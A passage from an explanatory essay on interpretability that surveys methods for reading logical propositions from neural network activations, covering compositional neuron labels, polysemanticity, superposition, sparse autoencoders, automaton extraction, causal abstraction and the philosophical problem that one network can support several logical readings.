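They applied it to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula reached 0.17. It included pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, so the neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general. Some of the average gain is automatic, because a longer formula gives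 the search more ways to fit the data.

Even a high IoU doesn't show what an observer can infer from the neuron, because it mixes two figures. In the table above, the formula holds at 17 of the 20 pixels where the neuron is on (85%), and the neuron is on at 17 of the 24 pixels where the formula holds (71%). An observer who uses the neuron as a premise needs the first figure.

Mu and Andreas also examined a language network that classifies a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. One neuron had an IoU of 0.586, far higher than most, with a formula that amounts to "the first sentence contains a noun, and the second doesn't contain 'sleeping', 'alone' or 'nobody'". That is true of many sentence pairs, and Mu and Andreas list the neuron as unclear. Other neurons matched recognisable shortcuts, such as predicting a contradiction when "man" appears in the first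 sentence but not in the second. In this network, the better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was on (correlation −0.60), so a neuron that is easy to describe may be a sign of a weakness. In the image network the correlation was positive, at 0.31.

Beam search can miss the best formula. If a neuron responds to "A and B", both A and B may be so common that neither scores well alone, and the program discards them before trying them together. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those the method allows. When concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best ones. The new search guarantees only the best score, so it does not help if the data set has no label for what the neuron responds to.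 For example, Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" that apparently detects vertical rails, which had no label.

### Below the highest activations

A cut at the top 0.5% ignores nearly everything a neuron does. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sorted each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. These are their results for a layer with ReLU neurons:

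| Range of activation | Average IoU | Neurons with an unspecialised label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

An unspecialised label, such as "black OR blue OR grey", fits almost any image. La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of label when they ran the method on untrained networks. The least informative labels therefore have the best scores, which is another reason not to rely on IoU alone.

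Higher activation ranges often had more specific labels. One neuron responded to streets across its whole range, but to more specific street settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Neurons like this, which respond to unrelated things, are called polysemantic. Mu and Andreas had inspected 128 neurons at their highest activations and judged 31% of them polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons over the full range and found about 85%. Both figures depend on what the inspectors considered related, but the difference is large enough to suggest that using a single high threshold misses much of the polysemanticity.

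In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models. They recorded activations for texts from different classes, such as news about sport, business and technology, and selected the 30% of neurons most active for each class. In film reviews, positive and negative texts shared more than 60% of these neurons. But the activations for each class formed roughly a bell curve, and in the most active neurons the curves for different classes overlapped only a little. One neuron in a Llama model typically had intermediate activations for technology news. Among technology texts, its lower activations came from those that also touched on sport or world news, and its higher ones from those that also touched on business.

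A single cut can't isolate a concept in the middle of the range, so an observer needs at least two. Different averages also don't guarantee reliable readings. If two bell curves have the same width and their averages are two standard deviations apart, a cut halfway between them puts 16% of each class on the wrong side. In GPT-2, the curves overlapped substantially in the early layers and began to separate only around the fifth or sixth layer.

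### Labels from an ontology of two million classes

The image-neuron studies above take their candidate labels from the annotations of one data set. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, use an ontology, a list of classes that records which fall under which others. Theirs has about two million classes from Wikipedia. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, street and skyscraper, and examined the 64 neurons of a layer near the output.

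For each neuron, the researchers collected the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that produced at most 20%. A program then searched for a class, or a combination of classes, that covered the first group and excluded the second. This method, called concept induction, uses logical deduction from the objects that annotators had marked in each image.

Coverage, the share of these images that a label puts in the correct group, was above 0.96 for every neuron. But a poor label can have high coverage when most images belong to the second group. With 10 images in the first group and 990 in the second, a label that applies to no image scores 0.99. With two million classes to choose from, some will also fit by luck.

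Dalal and colleagues therefore tested each label on new images found by searching Google for it. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron. Fourteen neurons had never activated, and labels were confirmed for 20 of the other 50. The label "paper towels and jar" failed because none of its new images activated the neuron, although its coverage was 0.999.

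Images found with other search terms often activated the confirmed neurons too. The rate ranged from 16% to 85% and was above 60% for half of the 20 neurons. These figures probably count any activation above zero, although according to the paper's table they count only activations above 80% of the maximum. In a later analysis, the neuron with the 85% rate exceeded even 40% of its maximum for only about 20% of images that didn't show its concept.

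The consequences for a logical reading depend on how common the concept is. Suppose one image in ten shows it:

| Label | Target images that activate the neuron | Other images that do | Chance of the concept when on | Chance of the concept when off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open fireplace and coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% | 38% | 1.5% |
| crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% | 25% | 1.7% |
| skyscraper | 99.4% | 54.9% | 17% | 0.2% |
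| central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 11% | 3.2% |

An observer who sees the "skyscraper" neuron on learns little, because the chance of a skyscraper rises only from 10% to 17%, but seeing it off makes a skyscraper very unlikely. The confirmation test checks only whether the concept turns the neuron on, so by the same contraposition as in logical cells, it supports "off means no skyscraper" much better than "on means skyscraper". The false alarms may be somewhat exaggerated, because an image found by searching for "road and car" may well contain a crosswalk.

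The test also doesn't show which of several related labels fits a neuron best. Dalal and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to suggest labels from the same object lists, and 27 of its labels passed. Of these, 22 name one of the scenes the network was trained to recognise, such as "bathroom" or "street scene". For one neuron, both "shower stall and cistern" and "bathroom" passed. It may respond to bathrooms in general, and to shower stalls only because they are found there. As in the coloured-bar networks, neurons near the output may be closer to partial answers than to observations from which the answer follows.

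### Mixed neurons and spread-out concepts

Dalal and colleagues' results also show that some concepts are spread over several neurons. Three of the confirmed neurons have "skyscraper" in their labels. The neuron labelled "fire hydrant" activated for only 6% of hydrant images, less often than for other images, yet a classifier that used all 64 neurons could tell whether an image showed a hydrant with 96% accuracy. The layer as a whole therefore carried information about hydrants, or about something closely correlated with them, that the "fire hydrant" neuron did not.

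Both problems can have the same cause. Suppose two neurons can take negative values as well as positive ones. Sadness in a text adds 1 to both, while a question adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second:

| Text | Neuron 1 (h1) | Neuron 2 (h2) | (h1 + h2)/2 | (h1 − h2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sad | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| question | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| sad question | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

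With a threshold of 0.5, neuron 1 activates for sad texts and for questions. Neuron 2 activates for sad texts that are not questions. Neither neuron has a simple label, although the layer represents both concepts perfectly. The last two columns show that both concepts can be recovered by reading a weighted combination of neurons, called a direction, instead of a single neuron.

A layer can hold more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, three concepts can share two neurons if their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. An observer can score each concept by how far the activations point in its direction. A concept that appears alone scores 1, and the other two score −0.5. If two appear together, each scores 0.5 and the third scores −1. A threshold of 0.25 correctly identifies which concepts are present in all these cases. But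 if all three appear, the directions cancel and every score is 0. The arrangement works only when few concepts are present at once, and each concept's score depends on which others are present.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the data

A neuron's label can be wrong even when everyone agrees on it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT. For neuron 221, the pattern in these sentences varied with their source. Sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and sentences from novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

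On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four data sets. The patterns were real, since both people who judged the sentences found one in 80% of the lists for neurons but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences. They also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions, so BERT's individual neurons were no easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of them. Bau and colleagues had found that individual neurons in an image network were easier to interpret than such mixtures, though they used a different measure.

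Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each data set occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, but which sentences these are depends on the data set. So the label "asks what a song means" fits the neuron's strongest activations within Quora but fails once the inputs extend beyond it.

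The obvious remedy is to test a label on several data sets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers (2024)* suggests another: labelling neurons by the word they make the model more likely to produce next. Neurons labelled this way may behave more consistently, because the label describes their effect on the output rather than the texts that activate them. The paper also gives the variety of the texts it draws examples from as a reason to expect less of an illusion, but acknowledges that one could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

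### The philosophical objection

In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a more general objection in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They trained a network with four hidden neurons to judge 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false, then trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. The two networks had different weights throughout, and no particular group of weights stored the extra sentence.

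Ramsey, Stich and Garon were arguing against the ordinary idea of belief. We assume that a person can gain or lose one belief while keeping the others, and that one belief rather than another can be the reason for an action. Both assumptions require beliefs to be separate states. In the network, every weight helps to produce the answers to many sentences. If learning one sentence adds 0.3 to a weight and learning another subtracts 0.1, the weight changes by 0.2, and the two contributions can't be recovered from it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that it therefore makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works in the same way, there are no beliefs of the kind we ordinarily talk about.

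The philosopher Andy Clark replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked at the wrong level. Even when weights are thoroughly mixed, the activation patterns they produce can still fall into clear groups, which an observer can find by cluster analysis. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated this kind of reply. They objected that an activation pattern lasts only while the network processes an input, whereas people go on believing that dogs have fur when they are thinking about something else.

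That is a serious problem for a theory of belief but a much smaller one for a logical reading, because the observer wants to know which propositions hold for the current input, and activations are the natural place to look. The weights then correspond to rules for getting from one set of propositions to the next.

A concept spread over many neurons can also still be a separate state. In the example with sadness and questions, both neurons carry both concepts, yet subtracting 1 from each removes sadness and leaves the question untouched. Only experiments can show whether an ordinary network contains directions that are this easy to separate.

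### Learning directions and codes

Sparse autoencoders are the most common way to look for such directions. An encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of features and sets all but the k largest to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from those that remain:

rebuilt activations = D × top-k(E × activations + b) + c

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to minimise the error. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Because only a few features are active at a time, they can outnumber the neurons and still be told apart. Features are usually easier to label than neurons, but each one varies in strength, so an observer needs a threshold to turn it into a proposition.

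In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) gave each layer a list of learned directions, called codes, and replaced the layer's activations with the sum of the k codes closest to them in direction. If k is 1 and the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations (3, 1) and (6, 2) both become (1, 0). Each code is either used or not, with no strength for an observer to round.

They first tried this on sequences of two-digit numbers from an artificial machine with 100 states. Although each feedforward layer had only 128 neurons, codes appeared for individual states and for particular digits within a state. When a state's code was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average. The best single neuron, with its threshold set to find as many cases, was right 70.5% of the time.

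The model they analysed used one code at a time, and only 64% of the transitions in the sequences it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original model. With 128 codes at a time, 96% were valid. The number of codes used at a time, k, also affects how an observer can read the model. With one code per layer, the observer gets a single symbol from a list of 10,000, much like an entry in a lookup table. Several codes at once could act as separate premises, but their combinations are harder to interpret.

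Tamkin and colleagues also converted a language model with 410 million parameters. With eight codes for each attention head, it predicted the next token correctly 46.7% of the time, down from 50.5%. This was about as good as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. They found codes for months, negative emotions and other recognisable subjects, and used them to change what the model wrote about.

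### Whether strength still matters

Even within one task, only some features behave like on/off statements. Gao and colleagues traced how one of their small models predicts whether a string in Python code closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron has a positive activation for either kind of opening mark, so "on" means "this is a quotation mark". Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so thresholding it at zero would give the same "off" reading for a single mark as for no mark.

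They also state that if every activation above a threshold means the same thing, regardless of its strength, then replacing one such activation with any other that occurs in practice should leave the network's performance unchanged. In their rounding experiment, the models met this condition for only some tasks.

In ordinary sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the meaning of a feature can change with its strength. Quirke and colleagues describe one that responded to documentation inside Python code over the top 70% of its range and to many other kinds of text below that. Their binary features were meant to prevent this, but in the main experiments very common features without a clear meaning cancelled out the gain. One binary feature, labelled as the verb "search" and related words, got a perfect score even though it missed several occurrences of these words. The scoring method did not detect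 the misses because it compared the feature's examples with random text instead of similar text in which the feature was off.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that neural activations can never be fully divided into features with one meaning each, though they say they can't prove it. They connect this idea to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that the mind is holistic and not built from "logical atoms". It also resembles Ramsey, Stich and Garon's earlier objection.

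Their own appendix gives some reason for doubt. The main experiments used a model with 135 million parameters, but in a model with 1.7 billion, the binary features were easier to label even when common features counted for more, with an F1 score of 0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another. This was a single training run, so other runs may not show the same difference. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* also weakens the case, because its binary features rebuilt the original activations about as well as continuous ones and were less likely to be on most of the time. Its training objective discourages features that are on too often, so the very common features that worsened Quirke and colleagues' results may come partly from how they trained their features.

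## Why one network can support several logical readings

An observer who finds the right neurons or directions may still not know which propositions to attach to them. Suppose a neuron receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs their average, h = (x1 + x2)/2.

| x1 | x2 | h | On with a cut at 0.75? | On with a cut at 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | no | yes |
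| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The neuron computes AND with a cut at 0.75 and OR with a cut at 0.25. Moving the cut changes nothing in the network. Both readings are right for all four possible inputs, so further recordings cannot rule out either one.

### Grouping values and labelling them

The philosopher Oron Shagrir describes an electronic version of this neuron in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001). *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) discusses a circuit of this kind that handles 1 to 6 volts. Its output is low (1–2 volts) when both inputs are low, high (5–6 volts) when both are high, and medium (3–4 volts) otherwise. The circuit is an AND gate if medium counts as low and an OR gate if medium counts as high.

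*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, 2022) distinguishes this choice of grouping from the choice of what each group stands for. An observer can keep the grouping and let the higher voltage mean "false" at both the inputs and the output, which also turns AND into OR. But relabelling can't do everything that regrouping can. One of the paper's circuits outputs a high voltage when exactly one input is high, a low voltage when both are low, and a medium voltage otherwise. It computes XOR if medium counts as low and OR if medium counts as high, and no swap of "true" and "false" turns XOR into OR.

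Labelled inputs usually remove the relabelling problem for a neuron in a trained network. If people have marked which messages are sad, the observer can check whether "on" goes with sadness or with its absence. Without such labels, the problem can remain. For example, the rule "answer yes if exactly one of A and B is true" gives the same answers when both A and B are negated, so a network trained only to satisfy the rule could end up representing either A and B or their negations. d'Avila Garcez and Odense mention a similar problem called reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies a rule under an interpretation its designers didn't intend.

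### What the rest of the system does with the output

Shagrir argues that something outside the device has to determine which function it computes. *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes the same gate connected to sensors and a robotic arm in two ways. The arm's movement is explained by OR in one case and by AND in the other. Shagrir thinks the difference lies in what the voltages represent, such as pressure on the left side of the arm.

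Piccinini thinks that a device's immediate connections are enough to settle which logical reading is correct. Fresco and colleagues reply that they sometimes aren't. Their three-level circuit moves an arm by less than 45 degrees, by 45 to 90 degrees or by more than 90. Watching the arm doesn't settle whether a medium voltage counts as high, because it is just as unclear whether a medium swing counts as "moving". They propose to look instead at the purpose the output serves in the system's environment. Other philosophers keep the finest grouping, which here has three values.

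An observer of a neural network is in a better position, because the weights show exactly what the later neurons do with h. Here are four possibilities for the averaging neuron:

| What the next layer computes | Grouping of h that it uses |
|---|---|
| on if h ≥ 0.75 | 0 and 0.5 together (AND) |
| on if h ≥ 0.25 | 0.5 and 1 together (OR) |
| both of these, and the output is on if only the OR neuron is on | all three values separate (XOR) |
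| on if h + g ≥ 1, where g is another neuron's activation | depends on g |

In the third row, neither two-valued reading of h is sufficient. An observer who cuts at 0.75 reads (0, 0) and (0, 1) as the same state, although the network gives them different answers. In the fourth row, h has to reach 0.75 when g is 0.25, but it only has to reach 0.25 when g is 0.75. The neuron acts as an AND for some inputs and as an OR for others, so no fixed cut describes it. Most neurons in trained networks are more like the one in the fourth row than the one in the first, because the next layer adds up many activations before it applies its own activation function. The rest of the network can therefore determine how a neuron's activations are grouped, but there may be more than one grouping, and a grouping may have more than two groups.

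### Semantic encodings

d'Avila Garcez and Odense give the observer's choices a general form. Their definition has three ingredients:

- An encoding map assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network. In propositional logic, an interpretation is a truth assignment.
- The stable states are the ones that count. In a feedforward network these are the inputs paired with their outputs, and in a recurrent network they are the states, or the repeating cycle of states, in which it settles.
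- An aggregation rule combines the sets from all the stable states into one set, M_N. It usually takes their union or their intersection.

A knowledge base L is a set of sentences, and its models, M_L, are the interpretations that make all of them true. The network is a neural model of L if M_N is a non-empty subset of M_L. It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, the sentences true in every member of M_N are exactly those that L entails. d'Avila Garcez and Odense usually use the simpler condition M_N = M_L instead.

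In their example, a recurrent network has one neuron for A and one for B, and it always ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If M_N is the union of the sets of interpretations for these two states, it contains every interpretation in which A and B are both false or both true, so the network is a semantic encoding of "A if and only if B". The network is also a neural model of "if A then B", but not a semantic encoding of it, because "if B then A" is true throughout M_N and doesn't follow from "if A then B". If M_N is the intersection instead, it is empty, since no interpretation makes A both true and false.

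We apply the definition to the averaging neuron by letting A and B stand for its inputs and C for its output, and taking the union over the four input combinations. The network is a semantic encoding of "C if and only if both A and B" with a cut at 0.75, and of "C if and only if A or B" with a cut at 0.25. Both readings satisfy the definition because it is relative to a map that the observer chooses.

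If an observer can choose any map, the definition of encoding can become trivial. d'Avila Garcez and Odense imagine a network with a single stable state. For any consistent knowledge base L, in any logic, an observer can define a map that sends this state to the models of L, and the network then encodes L. They therefore allow only certain kinds of map, such as the one that pairs each neuron with one basic proposition. This restriction rules out the worst cases but leaves both AND and OR as possible readings, because the observer must still choose a threshold for a neuron with three values. They say that nobody has yet found general conditions for when a map is relevant to the data a network learned from.

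### Walls, rocks and lookup tables

d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this problem with one that the philosopher John Searle raised about the mind. Searle said that the wall behind him implements Wordstar, an early word processor, because a large enough wall contains some pattern of molecular movements with the same structure as the program. If so, the fact that a brain implements a program does not set it apart from a wall.

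Hilary Putnam gave a more explicit argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a machine is meant to pass through the states A, B, A, and a rock passes through the physical states s1, s2, s3 during the same period. If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2", the rock has gone through the machine's sequence of states. The same method works for any other sequence.

An observer can read a logical proposition into even an untrained network. If its random weights give a different pattern of activations for each of the four XOR inputs, the observer can define a proposition that is true of the patterns for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and false of the other two. The proposition is then true whenever exactly one input is 1 and false otherwise, so it gives the XOR of the inputs. But the observer's definition is a lookup table that contains the answers, and the network supplies only four distinct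 patterns.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the match has to cover what would have happened as well as what did happen. A machine's rules specify the next state for every state and every input. Putnam's definitions cover only the states the rock went through, so they don't guarantee that the rock would have followed the rules if it had started in a different state. Chalmers found that this requirement is still too weak for machines without inputs, because a rock with a clock and a dial could satisfy it. He therefore also required separate parts of the machine's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system.

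These conditions rule out the wall and the rock, but not the averaging neuron. Both of its readings give the right result for every input, including inputs that nobody tries. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and isn't alarmed by this. Having more than one reading matters more to an observer who wants to say which premises led to a particular answer.

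### Automata from recurrent networks

The same dispute arose over recurrent networks in the early 1990s. Researchers trained these networks to recognise sequences that follow a grammar, divided the range of each hidden neuron into intervals, and treated each combination of intervals as one state of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that the measurements can make a network look like a finite automaton, so the result may depend more on how the observer divides the activations than on the network.

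A single neuron is enough to illustrate the problem. Suppose it starts at 0 and replaces its activation h with (h + x)/2 whenever it reads a new input x, which is 0 or 1. After the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, its activations have been 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.6875. Different cuts turn it into different machines:

| Cuts | States | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | remembers the last input |
| 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 4 | remembers the last two inputs |
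| 1/3, 2/3 | 3 | counts up for a 1 and down for a 0, staying between 0 and 2 |

All three descriptions are exact. With eight equal intervals the machine stores the last three inputs, and with sixteen it stores the last four, so the observer can make the machine as complex as they like by using more intervals.

In this neuron, differences between states halve at every step. Kolen was also concerned about networks in which small differences grow. If the differences double at each step, two activations 0.001 apart are about 0.5 apart after nine steps. The observer puts both into the same interval at first, but they soon lead to different states, so the extracted machine can't predict the network for long.

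Later work answered part of this criticism by taking the network's outputs into account. Suppose an output neuron is on when h is at least 2/3. The cut at 1/2 fails because it treats 0.5 and 0.75 as the same state, although they lead to different outputs. The four equal intervals fail for the same reason, since 0.5 and 0.6875 fall in the same interval. The counting machine reproduces the outputs, and no machine with fewer states does.

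Mike Casey generalised this idea in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996). He proved that if a recurrent network reliably behaves like a finite automaton, even with some noise in its activations, it must organise those activations to mimic the states of the smallest automaton with that behaviour. The theorem does not apply to the neuron in the example, which does not count reliably under noise. The input 1 leaves the counter at 1 with an activation of 0.5, and the input 1, 1 leaves it at 2 with an activation of 0.75. If the inputs 0, 1 then follow five times, the counts are again 1 and 2, but the activations differ by only 0.00024, so a little noise would make them indistinguishable.

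Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, start with a coarse partition of the network's activations and refine it only where needed. Their program builds an automaton from the network's outputs on selected sequences and compares it with the partition. When the two differ on a sequence, the program runs the network on it, then corrects the automaton or splits a region of the partition, depending on which was wrong. This makes the automaton a better description of which sequences the network accepts, but, as with XOR, networks with different hidden states can produce the same outputs.

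### How many readings a small network allows

Méloux and colleagues used two strategies to count the readings of networks that compute Boolean functions such as XOR. These networks were small enough to search thoroughly.

The first strategy begins with the network. A program lists its subnetworks, runs each one with everything else removed, and keeps those that still get every answer right. It then goes through each surviving subnetwork layer by layer, looking for cuts that make each neuron's activation match a logic gate applied to the neurons before it.

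The other strategy starts with a formula. The program looks for neurons that could hold the formula's intermediate values and tests each match by intervening on the formula and the network together.

In the XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 subnetworks gave perfect answers. They had an average of 535.8 logical interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting from only two formulas, Méloux and colleagues found another 159 ways to match a formula to the network without errors. They didn't count swaps of 0 and 1 as different, and they considered only gates on single neurons when interpreting the subnetworks, so a broader search would have found more.

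A second XOR network contains a trained version of the averaging neuron. One neuron in its first hidden layer computes "not both" with a cut at −0.003 and "neither" with a cut at 0.321. Another neuron in the layer does the same with cuts at 0.230 and 0.693. The network needs both propositions to compute XOR, but either neuron can supply either one:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
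| 12 interpretations | not both | neither |
| 12 interpretations | neither | not both |

These 24 interpretations of one subnetwork use only six different sets of cuts. Interpretations with the same cuts differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values that XOR inputs never produce. For example, the last gate, with inputs P and Q, could be "not P" or "Q and not P". These differ only when P and Q are both false, which never happens here. The tens of thousands of interpretations in the main example probably include many that differ only in this way. But the six sets of cuts divide the activations differently, so success on every input is not enough to identify a single interpretation.

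Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks with two hidden layers and varied the number of neurons in each layer:

| Strategy | Median number of readings, 2 neurons per layer | Median, 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with the network | 38 | 910,000 |
| Begin with a formula | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match when the search began with a formula, and none did when the search began with the network. The number of readings fell as networks computed more logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates. This makes sense, since a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons.

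They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last part, with three layers of three neurons and an output, had 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced its answers. They couldn't search the rest of the network, so 3,209 is a count of subnetworks rather than logical readings. Still, the result suggests that the problem persists with more realistic data.

Choosing the smallest subnetwork also left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an observer needs a single explanation. If the aim is to predict or control the network, several may do equally well. A logical reading meant to explain why the network gives an answer needs more than prediction or control, because "not both" and "neither" are different reasons.

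### What a flexible map can do

In causal abstraction, the theory behind tests that intervene on an algorithm and a network together, an alignment map specifies which part of the network's activations corresponds to a variable in the algorithm. The map can pick out neurons directly, or it can first transform the whole layer into new coordinates, so a reading doesn't have to use single neurons.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this transformation can be any reversible function, the test can always succeed. Their theorem has five assumptions:

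1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The layers have enough neurons, in a suitable order, for all the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly on changes that copy values from one input to another. The proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so those patterns identify the inputs involved. For each combination of inputs, the map can then supply activations that make the later layers output the algorithm's answer. The averaging neuron alone doesn't meet the second assumption, because it gives 0.5 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0).

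Sutter and colleagues tested three kinds of map. The simplest picks out individual neurons, a linear map picks out directions, and the most flexible is a reversible neural network. They measured how often the network gave the algorithm's answer after a change.

In one task, a small network receives four groups of numbers and must decide whether the first two groups are equal to each other exactly when the last two are. With linear maps, an algorithm that compares each pair separately matched the first layers much better than the third. An observer might conclude that the network makes the comparisons early. With the flexible maps, however, all the layers matched almost perfectly. Even a network with random weights reached a match of over 80%.

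The other main task uses language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In one example, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, then reads a sentence about Kristi giving it away that stops before the recipient's name, and has to answer "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, although untrained models can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with a flexible map the algorithm matched it almost perfectly from the start of training. With a linear map, the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

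In practice, these maps can't do everything the theorem allows. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first group of numbers, and every map matched it only about 50% of the time. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible maps were too small. The match was also poor when they tested the language models on names that weren't used to train the map. A map that identified where the model represents the order of the names should have worked for new names too.

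### What each restriction removes

Researchers have proposed several restrictions on the observer's map. They deal with different ambiguities:

| Restriction | What it rules out | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple map, such as one cut per neuron | maps that look up the answer | the position of the cut, and the choice between similar neurons |
| Propositions fixed beforehand | labels chosen to fit the recordings | several fixed propositions that all fit |
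| Same map on new data | maps that memorised their examples, and propositions that coincide only in the old data | propositions that coincide in the new data too |
| Matching counterfactuals | copies that the network doesn't use, and gates that behave differently in states that normally never occur | algorithms that predict the same result for every change tested |

Allowing only simple maps is the best defence against the lookup tables of Putnam, Searle and Sutter and colleagues, but it needs justification, since a network may represent a proposition in a complicated way. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Even linear maps aren't completely reliable, because they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the language model answered correctly.

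Fixing the propositions beforehand prevents the observer from inventing the proposition "the patterns for (0, 1) and (1, 0)" after seeing the activations. But if the list includes both "both inputs are 1" and "at least one input is 1", the averaging neuron fits both. New data can't separate these readings, because the neuron has only four possible inputs. New data helped much more in the coloured-bar experiments, where swapping the colours showed that supposed "red" neurons responded to the longer bar.

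Counterfactuals distinguish AND from OR when a later neuron applies a single threshold. Setting h to 0.5 instead of 1 switches the later neuron off if its threshold is 0.75 (AND) but leaves it on if its threshold is 0.25 (OR). However, Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps passed such tests on untrained models, so matching counterfactuals means little unless the map is also simple or works on new data. Méloux and colleagues combined simple maps with matching counterfactuals in the search that began with a formula, and still found several readings.

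A more specific test could help interpret the two neurons that can exchange "not both" and "neither". For the input (0, 1), both neurons are at the middle of their three levels. Suppose an observer raises only the first neuron to its top level. If it stands for "not both", it was already on, and the subnetwork should still output 1. If it stands for "neither", raising it switches it on, and the output should change to 0. If the output instead shifts gradually as the activation rises, both readings are wrong, and the observer has to keep more than two values.

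## Testing whether the network uses the propositions

To test the use claim, an observer has to change activations and check whether the network's answer changes as the reading predicts.

### Why decoding is not enough

Allen's observer models are probes, which are models that learn to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. By his definition, a group of neurons denotes a property if an observer model can predict the property from those neurons with a score above a chosen threshold. The definition doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with the neurons, and Allen never changed an activation in his chess experiment.

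Some of his observers were neural networks, and one had three layers of 256 neurons, twice the width of the chess network's layers. Such an observer can compute things that the chess network does not. If the activations preserve the positions of the pieces, the observer can learn the rules for check and apply them itself. Allen similarly points out that a full representation of an agent's surroundings entails many facts that it may not represent explicitly. For "White is in check", his linear observer had an F1 score of 0.09, which an observer can get by always answering "yes". A convolutional observer reached 0.15, so the activations probably hold some information about check, but the observer may have computed much of the answer itself.

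*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists two further problems. A probe may respond to something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Later layers may never use the property.

The second problem can arise even in neurons that the network needs. Suppose the XOR network has a third input, x3, and both hidden neurons add 3 × x3 to their usual activations. The output neuron still comes on when h1 − h2 is at least 1.

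| x1, x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
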